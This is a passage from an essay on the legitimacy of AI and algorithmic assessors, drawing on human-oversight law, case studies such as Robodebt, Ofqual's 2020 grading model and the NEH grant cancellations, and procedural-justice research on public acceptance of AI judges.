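Elish does not think the human operator always takes the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians. She thinks this was partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. An examination board could make a fair investigation easier by recording how long its examiners had for each script and how often they changed a mark.

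### Does human oversight help?

Green mainly criticizes rules that require a human to oversee a government's algorithms. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. He found little evidence that people can do what these rules expect of them.

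He argues that the rules can do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, was imperfect, but it let judges consider the scores in sentencing because they could use their discretion. If judges are bad at noticing when such a tool is wrong, their discretion does little to correct its errors, even though the court relied on that discretion to justify allowing the scores.

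Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval. A licensing board could run the necessary test by having examiners mark the same scripts with and without the AI system's help.

His criticism is strongest when the signer is supposed to catch mistakes. A signature can also settle who has to answer for a decision, as when a minister takes responsibility for an official's decision she never saw. An institution can reasonably want a signature for this purpose, but it should not then tell candidates that a human has checked their results.

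Some evidence also suggests that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who used a risk score to screen reports of child neglect in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow those. They could check the score against information about the family and the allegation, whereas the examiner with a minute per essay has much less to check a score against.

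In the best large trial of humans and AI working together on reviews, the human judged the paper first. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that read reviews submitted to ICLR 2025 and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers. It checked for vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper had already answered. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, an AI model, the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

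Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for this treatment. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6 per cent revised their reviews, compared with 9.4 per cent of the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time.

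This is good evidence that AI can help a reviewer express a judgment, but weaker evidence that it makes the judgment more accurate. The 100 reviews came from people who had adopted most of the suggestions, and nobody checked whether the revised criticisms were right. The acceptance rate was 32.3 per cent for papers with at least one review in the treatment group and 30.8 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

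The system did not suggest new criticisms, and most reviewers might have ignored them if it had. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had used the system. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper.

### What the law counts as human involvement

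Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions. Read literally, it would let an institution avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each decision without reviewing it. Regulators have tried to prevent that. Green quotes European guidance that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and a statement by Britain's data protection regulator that a decision can still fall under Article 22 if a human has "rubberstamped" it.

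In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score that a lender relied on heavily as itself an automated decision. The lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA, the credit agency, argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, applicants would have had nobody to question, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been required to explain it.

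An examination board that changed only one in 1,000 of its AI assessor's marks could be in the same position as that lender, or the assessor could be making only one mistake in 1,000 and the examiner catching every one. The board could find out which by adding some deliberately wrong marks to the pile and counting how many the examiner caught. Airports test their baggage screeners in much the same way, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays.

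The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes systems that grade students or help judges apply the law, but not those that review papers for journals. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

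In a January working paper on AI in marking, England's exams regulator restated that an exam board may not use AI as the sole means of determining a student's mark (Ofqual, 2026). Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* traces the rule to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

That definition determines who may award a mark, but a person who only reviews an AI system's marks also meets it, and it does not specify how carefully she must review them. Ofqual (2024) first set out its general policy on AI in April of that year and revised it in July 2026. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association called the revision an important milestone and said the challenge was no longer deciding whether AI has a place in assessment.

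### Who owns the judgment

Most of these rules concern whether someone used AI, or whether a human was involved. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that institutions should instead ask who owns each judgment, meaning who understands it, endorses it and will answer for it. A referee who has a model tidy up her own criticisms still owns them, but if she submits a model's objections without being able to evaluate them, nobody owns them.

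ICML could not tell these two referees apart using its hidden instructions. Agarwal and colleagues deleted the reviews that the instructions exposed and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using AI in more than half of their reviews. All of the reviewers caught this way had broken their agreement, but some may have been able to defend everything they submitted.

*AI's latest casualty* makes the related argument that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace the judgments in it. Ye thinks tracing is useful but insufficient. A log might show that an objection to a paper's method first came from a model, but not whether the referee then checked the objection and agreed with it.

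Ye proposes that institutions identify the judgments that a person must own, such as a referee's assessment of novelty, the main weaknesses she identifies and her final recommendation. Ye also proposes that people be able to disclose AI use without automatically losing credit for their work, citing a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. An institution can also label a review as AI-generated and ask nobody to sign it, as the AAAI-26 pilot did. In the ICML survey, 54 per cent of respondents supported trying something similar.

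Checking ownership need not take much work. ICML's main track had 90,822 reviews and more than 1,700 area chairs. If the chairs had telephoned the referees behind a random 1 per cent of the reviews and asked them to explain their main criticism, only about half of the chairs would have had to make a call, and only one each. A referee who prepared by studying the AI's objection until she understood it and was ready to answer for it would then own it in Ye's sense.

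It would be harder to find out whether she would have reached the same judgment herself, because people are good at defending views they did not start with. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked people to rate their agreement with moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of some statements. Most people accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many then argued for it. A conference could reduce this problem by having referees submit a verdict before they see the AI's, much as the reviewers in the ICLR trial did. If a referee then changed her verdict, the editor could ask her why.

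## What failed when institutions automated their judgments

Some institutions have let a formula or a model do most of the judging, with little or no human review. Several of these systems collapsed publicly, and courts and inquiries documented them in detail. A useful question about each is what people could still have complained about if every output had been right.

### A strong pupil in a weak school

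England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Schools instead sent exam boards the grade each pupil would probably have got in each subject, and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected teachers to be generous, so it used a statistical model to keep results close to those of earlier years.

*The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020), a guide from the exam board Pearson, describes how the boards calculated that year's grades. They took a school's results in a subject from 2017 to 2019, adjusted them for differences in earlier attainment between those pupils and the 2020 pupils, and assigned the predicted grades in rank order. They used the grades teachers had proposed only in small classes.

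Suppose Amina is the best chemist her school has taught in years, and her teachers predict an A*. Over the previous three years, 60 of the school's pupils took A-level chemistry. Six got a B, 18 a C, 24 a D and 12 an E. Amina's class has 20 pupils whose earlier results are similar to their predecessors', so it gets two Bs, six Cs, eight Ds and four Es. Her teachers rank her first in the class, so she gets one of the two Bs.

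The adjustment for earlier attainment would help her little, because it applies to the whole class. Even if 40 per cent of pupils nationally with her earlier results go on to get an A or better, she raises the expected share of those grades in a class of 20 by only two percentage points, or less than half of one such grade.

If Amina had been twice as good at chemistry, she would still have come first and still have got a B. The attendance figures in the stadium example had a similar defect, since they would have been practically the same if John had bought a ticket. Ofqual knew that the model would misjudge some people, and its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes how it tried to identify them.

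When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of the grades in England, some 280,000, were lower than the schools had proposed. Students protested, and could appeal only through their schools. The government relented four days later. Students received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Ofqual concedes in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* that the original process "did not command public confidence".

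Critics said the model favoured private schools, partly because it relied on teachers' grades in very small classes, which are more common in private schools. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that the adjustments were similar across social groups, and that at the top grades they were larger for better-off students. These findings are some evidence against class bias, but they don't address Amina's complaint about her own grade.

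The model probably forecast national results better than the teachers did. Once the teachers' grades counted, the share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths. Ordinary exams also produce wrong grades. In 2018, Ofqual estimated that candidates in English language and literature had only about an even chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given them.

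Even if the model correctly predicted that Amina would have got a B in the exam, she could still object that her grade depended mostly on what other people had done. Ofqual had standing, because the law made it responsible for exam standards and the education secretary had told it to act. But the system didn't take account of how good her own work was, and it gave her no way to contest the result herself.

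### Debts from an average

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and that it relied heavily on income averaging. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's data showed yearly income. Unless people proved otherwise, the department assumed they had earned that income in equal fortnightly amounts.

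In a simplified example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200. Ben earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job. He claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income, and correctly receives A$6,500.

The tax office's record shows that Ben earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. At that income, he would have been entitled to only A$100 a fortnight, so the department concludes that it overpaid him by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights. It sends him a demand for A$5,200, though he owes nothing.

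Averaging is accurate for people whose earnings never change, but few of them need benefits for part of a year. An expert who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Ben could clear his name by finding payslips from several years earlier. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, but the automated system could start that many cases in a week.

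Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions struck down the use of income averaging, yet the scheme stayed in place until 2019. That November, the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government then stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

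The published totals differ because they count different things. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The inquiry had heard that officials ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal.

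Robodebt is the clearest failure of accuracy among these cases, but correct outputs would not have made it lawful. The department could recover real debts, but the law did not let it treat averaged income as proof that a debt existed. If someone had earned exactly A$1,000 every fortnight without reporting it, the formula would have produced the right sum, but the department would still have needed evidence of those earnings before demanding the money. In the test case, the Federal Court declared that the information the department relied on could not have satisfied a decision-maker that the debt existed.

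Accountability also failed, even though people could appeal and sometimes won. The department could treat each defeat as settling only that person's debt and keep using the same method against everyone else.

### The Dutch childcare allowance

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. The country's data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as one indicator of risk. It ruled this discriminatory and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials checking applications were not told why an application had scored highly.

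Parents could lose their entire childcare allowance over a small fault. Suppose a year's childcare cost €10,000, of which the allowance covered €9,000. A parent who could prove she had paid €800 of her €1,000 share, but not the other €200, might have to repay the whole €9,000. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

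Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the compensation scheme has since recognised around 40,000. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

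It is hard to say how much of this harm the model caused. Many parents got into trouble because officials were investigating their childcare agency, and lawyers and judges had decided that parents should lose their whole allowance over small faults.

Still, a model like this can be unfair even if every mistake it leads officials to is real. Imagine 1,000 Dutch families and 1,000 foreign ones, with 100 in each group who have made a mistake. If officials check a random tenth of the Dutch families and a random half of the foreign ones, they will find about 10 mistakes in the first group and 50 in the second. All 60 findings are correct, but a foreign family that made a mistake was five times as likely to be caught.

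Being able to appeal to a court was not enough either, because for years the court enforced the same harsh rule as the tax authority. In 2021, the court acknowledged that it had stuck to that rule for too long.

### Scores that teachers could not check

Houston's school district, which employed more than 10,000 teachers, used a system called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss and which should get bonuses. A private company ran the software and kept the details secret. Roughly, it predicted pupils' test scores from their earlier scores and compared the predictions with the actual results. If a class was expected to average 70 but averaged 66, the teacher's score fell.

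Seven teachers and their union sued in 2014. In May 2017, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable for the school district to use at all (*Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). According to Midpage's digest of the case, *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a Tennessee court had upheld a similar system the year before as a blunt but permissible tool.

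The teachers did better with their complaint that they had no way to check their scores. Public employees in the United States are often entitled to a fair procedure before they lose their jobs, and the court held that this claim could go to trial. In a passage reproduced by the education historian Diane Ravitch (2017), the court quotes the district explaining that it would not recalculate a teacher's score because changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and could change every other teacher's score.

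The second reason troubled the court more than the first. If the software compares teachers with each other, an error in one teacher's data can affect a colleague across the city who has no way of knowing about it. The court called this a "house-of-cards fragility".

The district settled that October. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' union, reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. The district also paid $237,000 toward the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

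Of all these cases, Houston's comes closest to one in which only accountability was missing. The district was entitled to dismiss teachers, and the court did not need to find that any score was wrong. Accuracy was still part of the issue, because the right to check a score matters partly for catching mistakes. Nobody would bother to check a score they knew to be perfect. But the teachers could not know how accurate the scores were, and a teacher dismissed over a correct score could not tell it from a wrong one.

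### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US federal agency that funds scholarship. Panels of experts, the agency's staff and an advisory council normally review an application before the chair decides. In April 2025, more than 1,400 people and organisations that had passed this review lost their grants, worth over $100 million in total.

The federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) describes how this happened in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The choice was up to two men in their twenties from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump had created that year. Neither had experience awarding grants or assessing humanities research.

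The agency's staff had already rated grants for their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. One of the men, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff considered unconnected. He gave ChatGPT the grants' short descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI or read the applications.

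ChatGPT returned "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities. It also described a project to digitise old books with movable flaps as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He urged DOGE to spare projects whose listed rationale showed no link with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague rejected the advice. DOGE sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom, whereas the arbitrator in the ARIHQ case had signed his own award.

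McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful. They punished grantees for the viewpoints in their work, breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and were carried out by officials who had no statutory authority to cancel grants. The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. She answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that the officials had adopted its rationales as their own. On her reasoning, using ChatGPT did not reduce the government's responsibility for the decisions.

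She also observed that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because a grant marked as DEI would be cancelled either way. Many grants without that label were cancelled too. DOGE put 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so it cancelled roughly 97 per cent. ChatGPT's answers can't have changed that total much. They mostly supplied reasons, and a better model would have given more convincing ones for many of the same cancellations.

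Even perfect classification would therefore not have given DOGE standing. And if Congress had given DOGE the power to cancel grants, cancelling them for their viewpoint would still have violated the First Amendment. None of the four sources of authority deals with this problem directly. A gatekeeper can be accurate, accountable and properly appointed, and still apply a standard that nobody should apply. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule is another example of such a standard.

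The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August 2026. McMahon's order forbids the government to give effect to the cancellations but does not require it to pay any grant immediately.

### Would a better model have helped?

Supporters of AI assessors could fairly object that most of these disasters came from bad policy or crude arithmetic, such as dividing a yearly income by 26, rather than from artificial intelligence. If asked whether a yearly income shows what someone earned in a particular fortnight, a current language model would almost certainly answer no. Given Amina's coursework, it could have assessed her chemistry instead of her school's past results. The cases are also a biased sample, because systems that work well for years rarely prompt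 a public inquiry.

The objection holds against using Robodebt to predict how often today's models make mistakes. It also rightly puts some of the blame on people. The humanities cancellations would have been just as unlawful if Fox had read every application himself, and the Dutch rule would have been just as harsh if officials had chosen the families at random.

Better accuracy does much less about the failures that had nothing to do with mistakes. Even with a far better model, Houston's teachers could not have checked their scores unless the company had also given them access to it. Officials ignored tribunals when the system was usually wrong, and they would have found that even easier if it had usually been right.

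A more accurate system can also make its remaining errors harder to contest. If 99 per cent of 400,000 debt notices had been correct, 4,000 people would still have received false ones. Robodebt's false debts were so common that lawyers could recognise the same error in one client after another, but these 4,000 people would have been harder to find. Tribunal members who knew the system's record would have had good reason to doubt them, and each would have needed a better explanation than Ben did to be believed.

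### A formula that decides who gets a liver

Some crude formulas work well. Since 2002 the United States has ranked most adults waiting for a liver transplant largely by their MELD score, which estimates their risk of dying within three months without one. Blood type and distance from the donor also matter, and a surgeon can decline an organ, so the system is only partly automatic. But surgeons and patients broadly accept the ranking, even though the stakes are much higher than in any examination.

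The original formula used three blood measurements. A patient with a creatinine of 1.5, a bilirubin of 4 and a clotting measure of 1.8 scored 22. If her bilirubin doubled, her score rose to 25 and she moved up the list. A change in Amina's own work could not change her grade in this way.

The formula is public, so the patient's doctor can calculate her score. If the doctor thinks the score understates her need, as it can with liver cancer, he can ask a panel of transplant specialists for an exception. The national transplant network, which operates under federal law, consults the public before it changes the rules. Researchers found that the formula underestimated how ill many women were, and since 2023 a new version has given women extra points.

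People now complain when officials depart from the ranking of patients waiting for transplants. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that officials had skipped patients on the waiting lists in nearly a fifth of the previous year's transplants from deceased donors.

Legal backing and medical data don't guarantee this kind of acceptance. Britain adopted a more elaborate formula for allocating donor livers in 2018, and critics have argued that it gives some younger patients low scores however ill they are. If the critics are right, those patients have much the same complaint as Amina.

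MELD has no reciprocity, because a formula can never be a patient subject to its own rankings. None of the failed systems failed mainly because it lacked reciprocity. The Dutch case is the most likely exception, because if officials had lived on that allowance themselves, they might have noticed sooner what it meant to repay all of it.

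## Whether people accept AI judgments, and what that shows

Surgeons and patients broadly accept the formula that ranks patients for liver transplants, but England's A-level students rejected Ofqual's grading formula within days. The psychologist Tom Tyler has spent much of his career studying what explains such differences. On Common Law, a University of Virginia podcast, he stated his question as "Why would people accept decisions made by legal authorities?"

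### Accepting a loss

Research on procedural justice studies what people think of how an authority reached its decision, as distinct from the decision itself. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker laid its foundations in the 1970s. Tyler (1988), in *What is Procedural Justice?*, drew on interviews with 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts.

The main finding of this research is that people prefer to win, but accept losing more readily if the authority treated them fairly. *To Be Fair* (2017), a plain summary of the research, lists what matters most to people: respect, a chance to tell their side, neutrality, and help in understanding the process. Suppose two tenants lose the same amount in disputes over their deposits. One judge listens to the tenant and explains the ruling, while the other glances at the file and announces it. The first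 tenant will usually find the loss easier to accept.

Thibaut and Walker thought people want a say because it gives them some control over the result. Tyler and Allan Lind thought having a say also shows people that the authority respects them as members of the community. In an experiment published in 1990, Lind and two colleagues found that people thought a decision fairer if they could comment on it, even when they spoke too late to change it. This is hard to explain if people want a say only to influence the outcome.

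The second explanation would make AI judges harder for people to accept. According to *How do the courts create popular legitimacy?*, public support for courts depends most on whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned about people, and less on whether they hear both sides and stay neutral. An AI judge could hear both sides, but people may not believe it cares about them.

### A day in robot court

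In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested how people see algorithmic judges. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read a story in which a man named John Smith lost a legal case. The case was a claim for a refund on a $2,500 camera, a request for bail, or a plea for a lighter sentence for manslaughter. A human decided the case in some versions and an algorithm did in others. The stories also varied in whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could trace how much each factor had counted in the decision.

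Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Replacing the human with an algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.47 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.30 and a traceable method by 0.31. A second study gave 5,086 people only the bail story. There, the algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.58 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.29 and a traceable method by 0.30.

In the second study, people considered an algorithm that offered both improvements about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But the improvements helped human judges about as much, so people still considered human judges fairer when the procedures were the same. The result is most useful to a court that can't afford a human hearing for everyone.

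Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also asked participants what they thought of the decision-maker. They estimate that beliefs about its accuracy explain 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about its thoroughness 27 per cent, beliefs about whether it understood John's perspective 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether he felt he had a voice 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that nobody can verify. If they are roughly right, people worried more about the algorithm's mistakes than about its lack of human concern, even though the story had described it as highly accurate.

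Whether people accept an algorithm may also depend on how much is at stake. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked each respondent to rate the legitimacy of 30 public decisions made by either a group of people or a computer program. The decisions ranged from which potholes to fix to whom to release on parole. The importance of a decision affected how legitimate it seemed when automated. Human oversight made automated decisions seem more legitimate even when they were likely to contain significant errors, and it helped most with parole, policing and healthcare. Yet respondents penalised human decision-makers more than algorithms for the same mistakes.

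In the robot court study, by contrast, the gap was not significantly larger for a prison sentence than for a camera. The findings may be compatible, because the studies asked different questions. Someone could think that a computer would follow a fair procedure in parole cases and still think that it should not decide them.

### Whether the gap has closed

These studies predate ChatGPT. In Switzerland, acceptance of AI fell after its release. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" for various decisions rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Attitudes may have changed again in the three years since.

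More recent experiments still find a gap when a machine decides alone, but also ways to shrink it. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) propose giving people reasons that address their own case. They showed 4,250 Germans letters refusing an asylum seeker's transfer, a daycare place and a place on a master's course. Some letters gave no reason, while others explained the refusal, for example by telling a mother that the daycare centres she had named were full.

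When decisions came without reasons, people rated automated ones more than half a point less fair than human ones on a seven-point scale. With individual reasons, the gap fell to about 0.2 points, and for university admissions it nearly disappeared. Letters from human officials gave the same reasons, but adding reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human decisions. This result favors AI judges more than the robot court result does, where both kinds of judge gained about equally.

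Adding a human seems to work even better. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants in total. The fairness gap disappeared overall when a human judge considered an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, although it closed only partly among Black liberals. The overall gap disappeared even when the judge barely scrutinised the recommendation. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

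Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much people would give up to have a human involved. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems, whose features varied at random, and asked them to choose one from each pair.

| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it (percentage points) |
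|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI help | 27.2 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers thus valued a human decision-maker about as much as avoiding two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They also seemed to value appeals for more than correcting mistakes. An appeal was worth almost the same to them whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If they had valued it only for the chance to reverse a wrongful rejection, it should have been worth about three times as much at the higher rate. The result fits Tyler and Lind's explanation, but job seekers may also have doubted that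 appeals work well at a company whose system makes so many mistakes.

All these experiments on AI decision-makers used descriptions of imaginary decisions. They are good evidence of how people react to the idea of an AI judge, but no participant had lost a case to a current model or read its reasons.

### Useful reviews and human gates

Researchers who rated real AI reviews in the AAAI-26 survey preferred them to human reviews on most criteria. Many ICML authors, though not most, insisted on reviewers who worked without AI. These were different groups, but one person could consistently hold both views, because thinking a review is useful is different from wanting its writer to decide.

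Suppose an AI review contains 20 comments, 15 of them right, and a human review contains six, all right. An author revising her paper might prefer the AI review, since she can use the 15 good comments and ignore the rest. But if the reviewer also decides whether to publish, one of the five bad comments could sink the paper. She would then have good reason to prefer the human, even though neither review has changed.

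People also seem to distinguish between checking whether someone has met a standard and making a harder judgment. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants found AI more acceptable for checking whether others met moral standards than for making moral decisions. They trusted it as a checker partly because it seemed to have no ulterior motives, but thought moral decisions needed a human touch. Referees do both. An author might be willing to let an AI check whether her statistics match her data, but want a person to decide whether her question was worth asking.

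People sometimes prefer an algorithm to a human decision-maker. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about redistributing money, more than 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a human to make the decision. Yet participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably. If the researchers had collected only those ratings, they might have concluded that people wanted humans in charge.

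A journal that wants to know whether authors would accept AI decisions therefore has to ask them directly, because it can't infer the answer from how much they liked the comments.

### What acceptance can prove

Eugene Volokh, who proposed judging AI judges by the opinions they write, says on his law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that "perception is reality in legal systems". If the public rejects a kind of judging, he writes, that may be reason enough not to use it, even if the public is being irrational. That is a good reason not to appoint a judge whom people would ignore, but it doesn't show that they are right to reject the judge.

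The political theorist David Beetham argued in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that power is legitimate when those in charge can justify it in terms of the beliefs of the people subject to it, which is different from those people believing that it is legitimate. If job seekers think a machine shouldn't reject anyone for a job without a chance to appeal, a hiring system without appeals would be hard to justify to them, even if they had never thought about whether it was legitimate. On this view, the experiments are most useful for finding out which standards people hold, and someone still has to check whether a particular system meets them.

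Acceptance can also be evidence about the system, because the people it judges may know things its operators don't. Many Robodebt victims knew they had not been overpaid. If people know their own cases, have read honest reasons for an AI assessor's decisions against them, and mostly accept those decisions, that is some evidence that the assessor judges well.

But an institution can also gain acceptance without explaining its decision. Some of Henning and Langenbach's letters stated only that the decision followed "the applicable regulations". This sentence gave applicants no information, but it raised fairness ratings by about 0.35 points. When a human official refused the university place, it worked about as well as real reasons.

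The psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had found something similar in 1978, when they had someone ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the person asking had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed to a bare request and 93 per cent to one that added "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference. People may be harder to fool when they have something to lose, which they did not in the German experiment.

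People's acceptance of a system is evidence that its human review is careful only to the extent that they would be less likely to accept a sham. Suppose 80 per cent of people would accept an AI assessor whose decisions a human carefully reviews, and 76 per cent would accept one whose decisions a human merely approves. If the two are equally likely at first, learning that a random person accepts the system raises the chance that the review is careful only from 50 to 51 per cent. The insensitivity that Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found suggests that real acceptance may be about as uninformative. Job seekers, too, only slightly preferred having a human decide every application to letting the AI reject some first, and the preference did not grow when the AI made more mistakes.

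The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. If a licensing board used an AI assessor for 20 years and told every candidate that it was objective, the candidates' agreement would add little evidence beyond the board's own assurance.

Some attempts to win acceptance are fair, though. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collected people's experiences of policy issues and an interactive display showed them to others. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display made participants see decisions that went against their own preferences as more legitimate. If the experiences were real and fairly chosen, participants had learned something relevant about why others disagreed with them. But an institution might get the same ratings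 without deserving them by showing only the stories that favoured its decision.

People's distrust can be mistaken as well. The Swiss became less willing to accept AI decisions while AI models were improving quickly, and participants in the robot court study doubted an algorithm that the story had called highly accurate. A low rating may also reflect people's experience with human decision-makers. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of the 2026 study, the fairness gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. That could mean Black participants trusted robot courts more, or human courts less.

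Institutions also can't infer from people's behaviour that they accept AI judgments. The job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 on average, but their willingness to apply to employers that used it at 3.24. About 8 per cent doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. Candidates for a professional licence have even less choice, since they must take the board's examination whatever they think of the examiner.

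## Ways an AI assessor could acquire authority

If an AI assessor is to have authority, the obvious source is the institution that uses it. Candidates who sit a board's examination because they have no choice do not give the examiner authority by taking part.

1. The authority to decide belongs to the institution, not to whoever does the judging.
2. An institution may choose the means by which it judges.
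3. An AI assessor is one of those means.
4. An AI assessor's judgments therefore carry the institution's authority.

This inheritance argument fits some cases, such as machine-scored multiple-choice tests, where a candidate who fails can't reasonably object that nobody appointed the scanner. But a different premise is hard to satisfy at each of the three gates.

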